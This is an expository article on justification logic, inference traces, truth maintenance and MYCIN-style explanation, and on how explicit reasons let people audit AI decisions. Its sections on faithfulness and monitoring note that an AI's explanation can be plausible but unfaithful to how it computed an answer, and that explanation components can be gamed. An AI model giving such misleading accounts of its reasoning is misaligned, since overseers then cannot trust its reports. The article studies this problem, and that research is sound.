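# Justification logic and formal argumentation as ways to make an AI system's reasons explicit

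## What does it mean to make a system's reasons explicit?

Justification logic and formal argumentation are two branches of logic that treat reasons as formal objects, which a person or program can inspect. In justification logic, a formula contains both a statement and a symbol that names the reason for it. In formal argumentation, a system lays out the arguments for and against a statement, marks which arguments attack which, and works out which can be accepted together. Both can replace or supplement the oldest way for a program to account for its answer, which is to print an inference trace, a record of the steps that led to the answer.

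In this field, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against a statement. It is explicit when the system holds it in a form that someone else can read and dispute. Many machines, such as thermostats, have no explicit reasons. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, but nothing inside it represents the cold as a reason for heating.

### Facts, rules and conclusions

The methods apply most directly to agents that work from stored facts and rules. An agent here is a program that takes in information and decides what to do or report. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Ericsson Research, describes the two central parts of such a system: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules in symbolic form, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to derive new statements. In one of the survey's examples, a telecommunications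 agent holds rules compiled from network manuals. When it receives a report that the network is dropping too many data packets, it chains rules together to conclude that a certain router port is congested.

Each link in that chain is an inference, a step from one or more statements (the premises) to another (the conclusion). A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier statements by an accepted rule. The last statement is the one the proof establishes.

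The arrow → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". Let D stand for "the drop rate is high", M for "the port is closed for maintenance" and Q for "the port is congested". Then (D ∧ ¬M) → Q means that if the drop rate is high and the port is not closed for maintenance, then the port is congested. An engine that has this rule and the facts D and ¬M can combine the facts into D ∧ ¬M and infer Q.

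This inference is deductive, because the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Deductive reasoning is also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the agent learns new facts about the network, its proof of Q is still valid.

Most practical reasoning is defeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, this means that the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so further information may overturn it. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, the fact that a thing looks red is a good reason to believe it is red, but the reason loses its force for anyone who learns that all the light in the room is red. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in 1949. A case may satisfy the standard definition of a contract, but an exceptional circumstance can still defeat the claim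 that a contract exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two objections to keeping deduction by writing every exception into the rule, as ¬M does above. Both appear in a discussion of scientific laws. The rules would become hopelessly long, and people know that there are exceptions they have not yet met and may be unable to imagine. AI researchers met the same problem in the 1960s, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to get programs to reason about actions. A program has to presume that an action will work once a short list of conditions holds, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Reasoning with such presumptions is no longer monotonic, which means that a new fact can force the program to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

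John Pollock, who worked on these questions as both a philosopher and a programmer, supplied much of the vocabulary. In *Justification and Defeat* he writes a reason as a pair ⟨Γ, p⟩, where Γ is a set of premises and p is the conclusion. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion. A prima facie reason only creates a presumption in its favour, and Pollock distinguishes two ways to defeat it. A rebuttal is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercut is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If an object looks red, learning that it is lit by red light is an undercut. It gives no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too. Testimony from someone who saw the object in daylight and found it white would be a rebuttal.

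### What "explain yourself" asks for

The demand that a system explain itself runs together three requests: how did it derive the conclusion, what supports the conclusion, and what counts against it? Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, invents a dialogue in which all three turn up. A program sorts pictures of arthropods, and a user wants to know why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs and that beetles have six, which is support. The user asks how it arrived at eight. It counted, the program replies, and it highlights the legs on the image; that is derivation. Then the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs as well, and the program has to deal with a consideration against its answer. (Its reply is that it only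 classifies arthropods.)

A good answer to one request may not help with the others. An accurate account of how a system derived a conclusion can describe bad reasoning, and a conclusion the system reached by luck can still have excellent support from logic and evidence. In the router example, Čyras and colleagues count as an explanation any smallest set of rules and facts that, together with the report of lost packets, is enough to yield the congested port. A trace of which rule fired when is optional. Several such sets can exist for the same conclusion, and one that supports it need not be the one the engine used to derive it.

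Considerations against a conclusion are the easiest to leave out. A deductive proof neither includes nor needs them, because nothing compatible with its premises could overturn its conclusion. But a defeasible conclusion is justified partly because no objection to it has succeeded, so a list of the points in its favour leaves out part of its justification.

### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

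Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and takes from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. An explanation of a program's output is then an account of what produced it. A justification gives grounds for thinking the decision is a good one, and need not describe how the system made it. Miller also notes, with an example from Daniel Dennett, that "why" can refer to a cause or a purpose. Planets are spherical because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them that way.

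Philosophers draw a related distinction for human conduct between normative and motivating reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, normative reasons favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, while motivating reasons are the ones the person took to favour it and acted on. For example, if someone sold a car on a whim when there were sound financial reasons to sell it, citing those reasons would justify the sale but misstate why the person sold the car.

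Arguments and explanations also differ in what the audience already accepts. *Resisting Explanation* describes an argument as giving grounds for believing its conclusion, whereas an explanation takes the conclusion as accepted and tries to make sense of it. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis therefore needs an argument. Logical entailment alone is not enough to provide one because, as the paper points out, any statement entails itself without being a reason to believe itself.

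So far "justification" has meant grounds in favour of a conclusion, but the word also has several narrower uses that differ from one another. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows a legal usage in which an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision and a justification adds why the decision is right and just, so the explanation is part of the justification. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) points out that some researchers in explainable AI use "explanation" and "justification" as synonyms, while others treat them as separate categories. Čyras and colleagues mention justification as the rationale behind each inferential step. They also report a technical sense from description logics (languages for storing definitions and facts about categories), where a justification is a minimal set of axioms that entails a result.

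In formal argumentation, "justified" is a status that an argument or action can have. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) gives the example of an agent that looks after a patient, where the action "warn" is justified and the action "charge" is rejected. The explanation is separate from this status. It states that, in this situation, minimising harm to the patient overrides the duties to do the patient good and to respect the patient's autonomy, both of which a warning would violate to some degree. In justification logic, by contrast, a justification is a term in the formal language, and the formula t:F means "t is a justification for F".

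Many of the first expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, explained their advice by putting the rules into words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that this proved inadequate and that developers began to add justifications, which are arguments for the particular decision. Researchers argued that these justifications made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also warns that justifications can turn into persuasion.

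A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because legal consequences depend on it.

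Neither user satisfaction nor user performance is a good test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think all-or-nothing faithfulness is probably out of reach for learned systems, and they want researchers to measure degrees of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive but miss the computations that influenced the output. How far this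 gap can be closed is a hard question, even for formal explanations. A program could look up its answer in a table and then construct a valid proof that does not describe how it got the answer.

### Why AI safety researchers want explicit reasons

People who oversee an AI system need to know more than whether its last output was acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for brainstorming at the Beneficial AI 2017 meeting, is a useful record of what the field hoped for before today's large language models. Under the heading of monitoring, Mallah wanted methods that show a human or software overseer, "to a degree", what an agent is doing, why it is doing it and which options it considered.

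One proposal is a protected audit trail, like an aircraft's black box, that would let investigators review what an agent encountered, inferred and decided. A complete log would overwhelm any reader, so Mallah suggested that it might be enough to report the major factors in a decision and what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A dialogue would help, because people could ask for more detail where they wanted it, provided the system had logged it. The document also warns that somebody may learn to game a component that produces explanations.

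Mallah's list overlaps with the three requests above but doesn't quite match them. An agent can report every alternative it considered and still omit the best objection to the one it chose.

### The penicillin case

A small example makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. In this invented case, which is far too simple to guide treatment, an agent advises a doctor on whether to give a patient penicillin. The agent has three facts and four rules.

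| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| T | A laboratory test for the infection is positive. |
| N | An old note in the patient's file records a penicillin allergy. |
| K | A later allergy test is negative. |
| r1 | From T, conclude P: prescribe penicillin. |
| r2 | From N, conclude G: the patient is allergic to penicillin. |
| r3 | From G, conclude ¬P: do not prescribe penicillin. This rule outranks r1. |
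| r4 | Given K, rule r2 does not apply. |

This gives three arguments. Argument A uses r1 to infer a prescription from the positive test. Argument B uses r2 to infer an allergy from the old note, then r3 to infer the opposite advice from the allergy. Argument C uses r4 to infer from the negative allergy test that r2 does not apply to this patient.

Suppose the agent receives the facts one at a time. With T alone, it advises penicillin. When N arrives, arguments A and B conflict, and B prevails because r3 outranks r1, so the agent withdraws its advice. When K arrives, argument C removes the first step of B, and the agent advises penicillin again. The advice changed twice even though the rules stayed the same and none of the facts turned out to be false.

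Argument C is an undercut. It stops the old note from counting as evidence of an allergy, but gives the agent no reason to conclude ¬G, that the patient doesn't have one. The agent therefore recommends penicillin without concluding whether the patient is allergic. A doctor who saw only "T, therefore P" couldn't tell that the agent had left this question open, or that the file contained a warning.

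## What does an inference trace record, and what does it leave out?

A rule-based program can record each inference it draws with little overhead. Its rules usually contain variables so that they cover any case. Rule r1 from the penicillin case, written in full, is "if x has a positive test for the infection, prescribe penicillin for x". To apply it, the program searches for a stored fact that fits the premise, finds that patient 7 has a positive test, and sets x to patient 7. This assignment is called a binding. The program then "fires" the rule, meaning it adds the conclusion, a penicillin prescription for patient 7, to its store. Inference tracking saves the rule, the facts that matched its premises, the bindings and the result each time a rule fires.

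Each record refers to the records that supplied its premises, so together they form a derivation tree. The conclusion is at the root, and the statements it was derived from are one level below. The branches end in facts supplied from outside, such as a test result.

### A trace of the penicillin case

This is the log for patient 7 when the three facts arrive one at a time. The binding is x = patient 7 throughout.

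| Entry | Event | Uses entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | none | T: the infection test is positive |
| 2 | r1 fires | 1 | P: prescribe penicillin |
| 3 | Input | none | N: an old note records an allergy |
| 4 | r2 fires | 3 | G: the patient is allergic |
| 5 | r3 fires | 4 | ¬P: do not prescribe penicillin |
| 6 | Conflict; r3 outranks r1 | 2, 5 | P withdrawn |
| 7 | Input | none | K: a later allergy test is negative |
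| 8 | r4 fires | 7 | r2 does not apply; G and ¬P withdrawn |
| 9 | r1 fires again | 1 | P: prescribe penicillin |

The log has nine entries, but the derivation tree for the final advice has a single step, from T to P. Nothing about the allergy belongs in that tree, because r1 has only one premise. A doctor who asks for the proof of P will therefore miss the old note and the later test, which are both in the full log.

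The log also depends on the order of events. If all three facts had been in the file from the start, an engine that checked r4 first would never have fired r2, and the log would contain no entry for G or ¬P. The facts, rules and advice would still be the same.

### How MYCIN answered HOW and WHY

The best-known explanation facility of this kind belonged to MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal. Any unsettled premise of a rule became a subgoal, which MYCIN tried to settle by applying more rules or asking the doctor. It saved this search in a "history tree" with one node for each goal. Each node held the question asked, the rules tried,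 whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed.

Doctors using MYCIN could type WHY to move up its tree of goals and rules, or HOW to move down. In a sample consultation, the doctor types WHY in response to a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN prints rule 37, listing the premises already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) separately from the one still open. If the infection did not start in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence" (a weight of 0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY produces the next goal up, which is to identify the organism, and the rule that connects its family to its identity. The doctor then types HOW to trace the claim about oxygen, and MYCIN prints rule 27. HOW for the gram stain produces the reply "You said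 so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN's rules used a language of about 60 primitive functions, each with a template for translation, so the program could print the rules in English without anyone writing a separate explanation for each one.

A derivation tree omits the alternatives the system rejected, which is a common complaint about traces. The complaint applies less to MYCIN's history tree, which also recorded failures. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have reached that conclusion and reported that it had never tried the rule because it had already established that the organism was not round. In another case, it reported that it had skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning, and it could print the circle on request. A similar record for the penicillin case would show that r2 failed because of K,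 but the doctor would still have to think to ask why the program had not concluded that there was an allergy.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support goes

The program can also use stored links to revise its beliefs. When K arrives and the program withdraws G, it has to find everything that depended on G and withdraw that too. Truth maintenance systems do this bookkeeping. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT, which described an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program. The inference engine draws the inferences and passes each one to the module, which stores it and works out which statements the program should currently believe. Those statements are labelled "in", and all others "out".

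The usual record in Doyle's system has two lists and a conclusion. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, gives the exact condition. If A is the list of statements that must be in, B the list that must be out and c the conclusion, then a set of beliefs S respects the record when

if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then c ∈ S.

In words, anyone who believes everything in A and nothing in B must also believe c. Doyle calls these records justifications, which adds another meaning to an overworked word. The penicillin case needs three of them, besides the facts:

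| Conclusion | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| P: prescribe | T | ¬P |
| G: allergic | N | K |
| ¬P: do not prescribe | G | nothing |

With T and N in and K out, G is in, so ¬P is in and P is out. When K comes in, G loses its support and goes out, so ¬P goes out too and P comes back in. The engine does not need to fire r1 again, because the old record is valid again. ¬G stays out, as the undercut requires.

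Doyle came to prefer the name "reason maintenance" to "truth maintenance", which overstates what the system does. The system guarantees that its beliefs fit the stored records and that each belief has a non-circular line of support from the starting facts. It does not check for logical contradictions. It treats P and ¬P as unrelated labels, and avoids believing both here only because ¬P is on P's "out" list. The guarantees also do not always determine a single set of beliefs. Two records that amount to "believe a unless b" and "believe b unless a" allow two different sets, and no set satisfies "believe a unless a".

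De Kleer found Doyle's kind of system inadequate for reasoning about electronic circuits, so he developed a different version. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) objects that Doyle's kind can hold only one state of belief at a time, so a program cannot compare two equally plausible solutions, as a doctor compares two diagnoses. In the assumption-based version, every statement carries a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. The label leaves out any set known to be contradictory, which de Kleer calls a "nogood".

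For the penicillin case, let a1 be the assumption that r1 is sound for this patient, and a2 the same assumption about r2. Given T and N, the label of P is {a1}, and G and ¬P both have the label {a2}. Since P and ¬P conflict, the engine reports {a1, a2} as a nogood. Both conclusions remain, because each still holds under its own assumption. When K arrives, {a2} becomes a nogood, so G and ¬P lose their labels and P keeps its label. Before K arrives, though, the engine can't choose between P and ¬P from the labels alone. The labels don't record the ranking of r3 above r1, so the engine has to apply it separately.

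A label shows which assumptions a conclusion ultimately depends on, but not the steps in between. To see those, a reader has to go back to the stored inferences. Labels can also take a lot of computation, since n assumptions can form 2ⁿ different sets. Neither kind of system checks the engine's inferences. De Kleer explains that the maintenance module treats statements only as symbols, so it stores bad inferences the same way as good ones.

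### The rationale behind a rule

The most serious criticism of traces came from Clancey (1983), who tried to teach with them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The rules were good enough to solve problems, but MYCIN's explanations were of surprisingly little use to students.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can show that MYCIN applied this rule to a six-year-old, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN worked without that information, so no record of its reasoning could contain it. But a doctor needs it to know when to break the rule. If an infection may kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, treating the infection matters more than avoiding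 stained teeth.

Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with a reason so slowly that they had clearly not been using it. So even a perfect trace of an expert's thinking might omit the rationale. In the terms of the previous section, the program's traces explain how it reached its advice but lack part of the justification for it. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". Much later, he thought he should have called them the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

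Adding the rationale raises the question of how far to explain. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can extend to the theory of chemical bonds, but few doctors would want that much detail. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already have, which is often more general than the rule. For example, one MYCIN rule links a low white blood cell count directly to three kinds of bacteria. The rule makes sense once somebody adds that such a patient has weak defences, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

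The numbers in a trace have the same defect. According to Clancey, the weights in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined probability, judgments of cost and benefit, and the importance of considering a disease when choosing treatment. Someone who reads a weight of 0.4 in a trace cannot separate these ingredients and may mistake the weight for a probability.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When the program asked for the patient's calcium level and the user asked why, it replied that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. It could not add that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had used that fact to write the code, but the code could run without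 it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the first and record how it did so. The writing program starts with a causal model of the body and general treatment principles. One principle is to lower the dose if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as too much of the drug. The program matches this principle against the causal model, finds that low potassium and high calcium both qualify, and writes a check for each. When the finished advisor prompts for the potassium level, a user who asks why gets the causal story and the principle from the record. By 1981, XPLAIN had reproduced major parts of the digitalis advisor. It can explain the advisor's checks this way, but not the causal links and treatment principles behind them, which it is simply given.

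### Strategy mixed with substance

A trace also mixes statements about the subject with instructions to the machine. One MYCIN rule links alcoholism to two of the bacteria that cause meningitis, and one of its premises is that the patient is over 17. The rule's author added this premise so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic; age is not evidence for either bacterium. In a printed trace, the premise looks the same as the others.

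The order of the premises matters too. Clancey shows that MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. This was a sensible plan, but it existed only in the order in which the rule writers had listed the clauses, so MYCIN could follow it but not explain it. In other places the order reflected no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often considered one thing before another only because somebody had typed in that rule first. Clancey's group rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately in general rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The group spent many hours with the original rule writers to establish what each clause was for.

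The clutter in the digitalis advisor's explanations was more trivial. Swartout prints its account of a check for an underactive thyroid, in which the program adds the condition to one list, removes it from another, sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adds the condition to a third list. Three of these four steps are record-keeping. The account never plainly states that the program is about to lower the dose, which is what a doctor would want to know.

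### Length, and attempts to shorten

The digitalis trace is short enough to read, but machine proofs can be far longer. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, proves that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are divided into two groups, at least one group contains a complete Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, which is too much for a person to read, but a program has checked it.

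One way to cope is to drop the steps and keep only the premises that matter. Čyras and colleagues list this under the name "axiom pinpointing". It finds the minimal sets of axioms that description logics call justifications. Suppose a drug database contains these four axioms:

1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
2. Every penicillin is a beta-lactam.
3. Every beta-lactam is an antibiotic.
4. Every penicillin is an antibiotic.

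The result "amoxicillin is an antibiotic" then has two justifications, {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. Someone who believes the result is wrong has to find a faulty axiom in each, because if only one justification is repaired, the other still supports the result. This makes pinpointing a good tool for debugging. De Kleer's labels apply the same idea to assumptions. But a minimal set can be hard to understand, since the reader has to work out how the axioms combine, and there may be very many sets. If a result depends on a chain of ten links and the database supports each link in two independent ways, the result has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications.

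Another approach keeps the steps but makes them larger. Xiaorong Huang's *Reconstructing Proofs at the Assertion Level* (1994) treats the use of a whole definition or theorem as one step. Suppose a proof has established that a belongs to the set U and that U is a subset of F. A mathematician concludes that a belongs to F "by the definition of subset". A formal proof takes about half a dozen smaller steps to unpack the definition, substitute U, F and a for its variables, and draw the conclusion. Condensing these into one step omits only details a mathematician doesn't need, and a program can expand the step again if anyone doubts it.

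Clancey and Swartout decided what to cut from explanations by purpose instead of logical size. Clancey wrote a program that removed clauses which only set the context or prevented silly questions. This left one clause in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules, and the program described that clause's role in the course of an infection. XPLAIN's explanations skipped steps that had been marked as record-keeping. XPLAIN also kept track of what it had already told the user, so after explaining the potassium question in full, it explained the calcium question more briefly and pointed out the similarity. Each method depends on someone's judgment about what the reader can do without, and a programmer may need to see a step that looks like clutter to a doctor.

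### What a trace guarantees

Despite these faults, there is a strong case that a symbolic system's trace is faithful. The digitalis advisor produced its explanations from its own code and a log of its execution. Swartout, who also showed the limits of this method, grants that it guarantees consistency between explanation and code. He contrasts it with "canned text", messages that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If someone later changes the code but not the message, the explanation no longer matches what the program does. The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer also lacks this guarantee, because the model may not compute its answer by the steps it has written.

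A derivation tree for a deductive conclusion is also complete, in the sense that if the conclusion is false, at least one of the facts or rules in the tree must be wrong. A person who goes through the tree carefully will therefore reach the error. This works less well for defeasible conclusions, because the fault may lie in an exception that nobody entered, which will not be in the tree.

A program can check a trace without repeating the search that produced it. It only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, which is much simpler than finding the proof and doesn't depend on the search program being correct. Such a checker could confirm all nine entries of the penicillin log, but it couldn't establish whether one negative allergy test is enough to set aside the old note, because the log includes r4 without giving a reason to accept it.

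## How does justification logic write down a reason?

Justification logic puts the reason inside the statement, so the rules that derive conclusions can also combine reasons and refer to them. A program's inference trace, by contrast, sits in a log, separate from the statements the program reasons with.

Justification logic grew partly out of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Since Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, epistemic logicians have written □F for "the agent knows F" or "the agent believes F". On Hintikka's account, the agent knows F if F is true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out that people do not defend claims to knowledge this way. Someone asked how they know that Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books and photographs.

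Plato's account defines knowledge as justified true belief, but □F covers only truth and belief. Justification logic adds the justification by replacing □F with t:F, where t is a justification term that names the agent's reason.

The idea also comes from mathematics. In 1933 Kurt Gödel proposed reading □F as "F is provable", and used a modal logic called S4 to describe provability. He noticed that if □F means that one particular formal system proves F, then S4 implies that the system proves its own consistency. His second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel observed that statements of the form "t is a proof of F" could help with this problem, but the lecture wasn't published until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had developed the same idea into the Logic of Proofs, or LP, the first justification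 logic.

### The grammar of reasons

The smallest terms are constants and variables. A constant (a, b, c) names a reason that the logic does not analyse further, usually the reason for accepting a logical axiom. A variable (x, y) stands for an unspecified reason. Three operations build larger terms from these.

Application, written s·t, represents a step of inference. Suppose a textbook passage s justifies "if this drug is a penicillin, it is an antibiotic", and the label t on the box justifies "this drug is a penicillin". Then s·t, the passage applied to the label, justifies "this drug is an antibiotic".

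The sum s+t combines the reasons s and t without inferring anything from them. It justifies whatever either of them justifies alone. The encyclopedia entry compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains sufficient evidence for a statement, so does the pair.

The checker produces !t, a reason to believe that t is a justification for F. If t is a mathematical proof, for example, !t could be a referee's report on it or the output of a program that has verified it.

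The main systems differ in which of these axioms they adopt:

| Axiom | Formula | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(A → B) → (t:A → [s·t]:B) | J, JT, LP |
| Sum | s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F | J, JT, LP |
| Factivity | t:F → F | JT, LP |
| Positive introspection | t:F → !t:(t:F) | LP |

All three systems also contain ordinary propositional logic, with the rule that A → B and A together yield B. J allows reasons that support false statements. JT adds factivity, which makes every justified statement true, and LP has all four axioms. Factivity suits mathematics, where a statement with a proof has to be true, but it does not suit an old note in a patient's file.

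These axioms define how reasons combine, but not what makes t a good reason for F. The user has to supply the starting reasons, much as a user of propositional logic has to supply the basic facts.

A constant specification lists which of the logic's axioms the agent accepts, using formulas such as c:A, where A is an axiom and c is the constant that justifies it. If the list is empty, the agent is an absolute sceptic, and the logic proves no formula of the form t:F outright. It can still prove that if x justifies one thing and y another, some compound term justifies a third. At the other extreme, J in its full form lets any constant justify any axiom. Lists in between can represent agents who have mastered only some of logic.

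### The red barn

A puzzle from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke shows what the terms add. In Fred Dretske's version, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. None of the fakes is red. The driver happens to look at a real red barn. Most people's intuition is that the driver does not know the object is a barn, since a fake would have looked the same. But the driver does know that it is a red barn, because no fake is red. These two judgments seem to conflict, since every red barn is a barn.

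In epistemic logic, with □ for belief, the case has three assumptions:

| Line | Formula | Status in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □Barn | belief, but not knowledge |
| 2 | □(Barn ∧ Red) | knowledge |
| 3 | □((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn) | knowledge of a logical truth |

Epistemic logic's version of the application axiom is □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which means that an agent who knows an implication and its premise also knows the conclusion. Applied to lines 2 and 3, the axiom yields □Barn as knowledge. But □Barn is also line 1, which is not knowledge in the story, so the driver seems to be a counterexample to the axiom.

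To write the same case in justification logic, let u be the driver's reason for believing that the object is a barn, namely that it looks like one. Let v be the reason for believing that it is a red barn, and a the reason for accepting the logical truth.

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u:Barn | assumption (belief only) |
| 2 | v:(Barn ∧ Red) | assumption (knowledge) |
| 3 | a:((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn) | assumption (knowledge) |
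| 4 | a:((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn) → (v:(Barn ∧ Red) → [a·v]:Barn) | application axiom |
| 5 | v:(Barn ∧ Red) → [a·v]:Barn | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | [a·v]:Barn | lines 2 and 5 |

Lines 1 and 6 now differ. The reason a·v lets the driver know that the object is a barn, but that doesn't make u a good enough reason. The term a·v shows that the driver first recognised a red barn and then dropped the word "red". The box loses this history because it reduces both u:Barn and [a·v]:Barn to □Barn.

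However, the story, not the logic, establishes that v is good enough for knowledge and u is not. It also supplies the fact that no fake barn is red. The terms keep the two reasons apart so that someone can assess each one.

### From proofs to terms, and from boxes to terms

The application axiom allows whole proofs to be converted into terms. If the constant specification provides a constant for every axiom, including the formulas in the specification itself, then for every theorem F there is a term p such that p:F is also a theorem. Logicians call this internalisation. The conversion goes through the proof line by line. Each axiom gets its constant, and a line F derived from earlier lines A → F and A, whose terms are s and t, gets the term s·t.

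The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justification Logic* builds a reason for "A and B" out of a reason for A and a reason for B:

1. A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is an axiom.
2. Let c be its constant, so c:(A → (B → (A ∧ B))).
3. If x:A, then application gives [c·x]:(B → (A ∧ B)).
4. If y:B as well, then application gives [[c·x]·y]:(A ∧ B).

The term [[c·x]·y] has the shape of a derivation tree, with one dot for each inference. The same method works for a proof that starts from premises, with the final term built from the terms for the premises. Fitting's *Quasi-Realization* states this general result, called the Lifting Lemma. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) describes the feature as the language reflecting its own proofs in its formulas.

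A term is more compact than a trace, but it leaves out the intermediate statements. Readers need a key that gives the statement each letter justifies to understand [[c·x]·y]. Like any proof, a correct term is a faithful explanation only if the program builds the term as it reasons.

A second result connects LP to the epistemic logic S4. Replacing each term in a theorem of LP with a box gives a theorem of S4. Artemov proved the harder converse, called the realization theorem, that one can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with terms to get a theorem of LP. Each box that belongs to an assumption becomes a variable, and each box that belongs to a conclusion becomes a term that may contain those variables. Fitting describes the variables as inputs and the terms as outputs.

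The supplement works through this theorem of S4:

□A ∨ □B → □(□A ∨ B)

The symbol ∨ means "or". In words, if the agent knows A or knows B, then the agent knows that either A is something the agent knows or B is true. The realized version is

x:A ∨ y:B → [a·!x + b·y]:(x:A ∨ B)

where the constant a justifies x:A → (x:A ∨ B) and b justifies B → (x:A ∨ B). To see why it holds, take the two possibilities separately. If x justifies A, the checker gives !x as a reason for x:A, and applying a to it gives a·!x as a reason for "x:A or B". If y justifies B, then b·y is a reason for the same statement. The theorem has to name one term that works in both cases, which is why LP needs the sum. The proof in S4 has nine lines. In LP it has four more, all of them there to reconcile the two terms, because the box never distinguished them.

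Programs can find such terms automatically, and Fitting's method for S4 comes with a Prolog implementation. But Roman Kuznets proved that realizing all of S4 requires self-referential constants, where a constant c justifies a statement that mentions c. LP handles these without contradiction, but they have no obvious counterpart among the reasons people give each other.

Researchers are still changing the language of terms. *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (2026) uses the terms of the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that underlies many programming languages, and adds the checker.

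### What makes t:F true

A model of justification logic extends Hintikka's picture. It has a set of possible worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which (the ones the agent considers possible), and an assignment of truth values to the basic statements at each world. It also has an evidence function E, where E(t, F) is the set of worlds at which t is relevant evidence for F. The formula t:F is true at a world w if it meets two conditions:

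- w belongs to E(t, F), and
- F is true at every world accessible from w.

The second condition is Hintikka's. The encyclopedia entry compares the first to the admissibility of evidence in court, because a jury should consider an admissible document without assuming that it settles the case. The evidence function must also respect the operations. For example, if s is relevant to A → B and t is relevant to A, then s·t must be relevant to B. Systems with factivity also require each world to be accessible from itself, so that whatever the agent justifiably believes is true.

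A justification can therefore fail in two ways, and the supplement gives a one-world model of each. In both models, x:A is true but x:(A ∧ B) is false. In the first, x is relevant evidence for everything, but B is false. In the second, A and B are both true, but x is evidence for A and nothing else.

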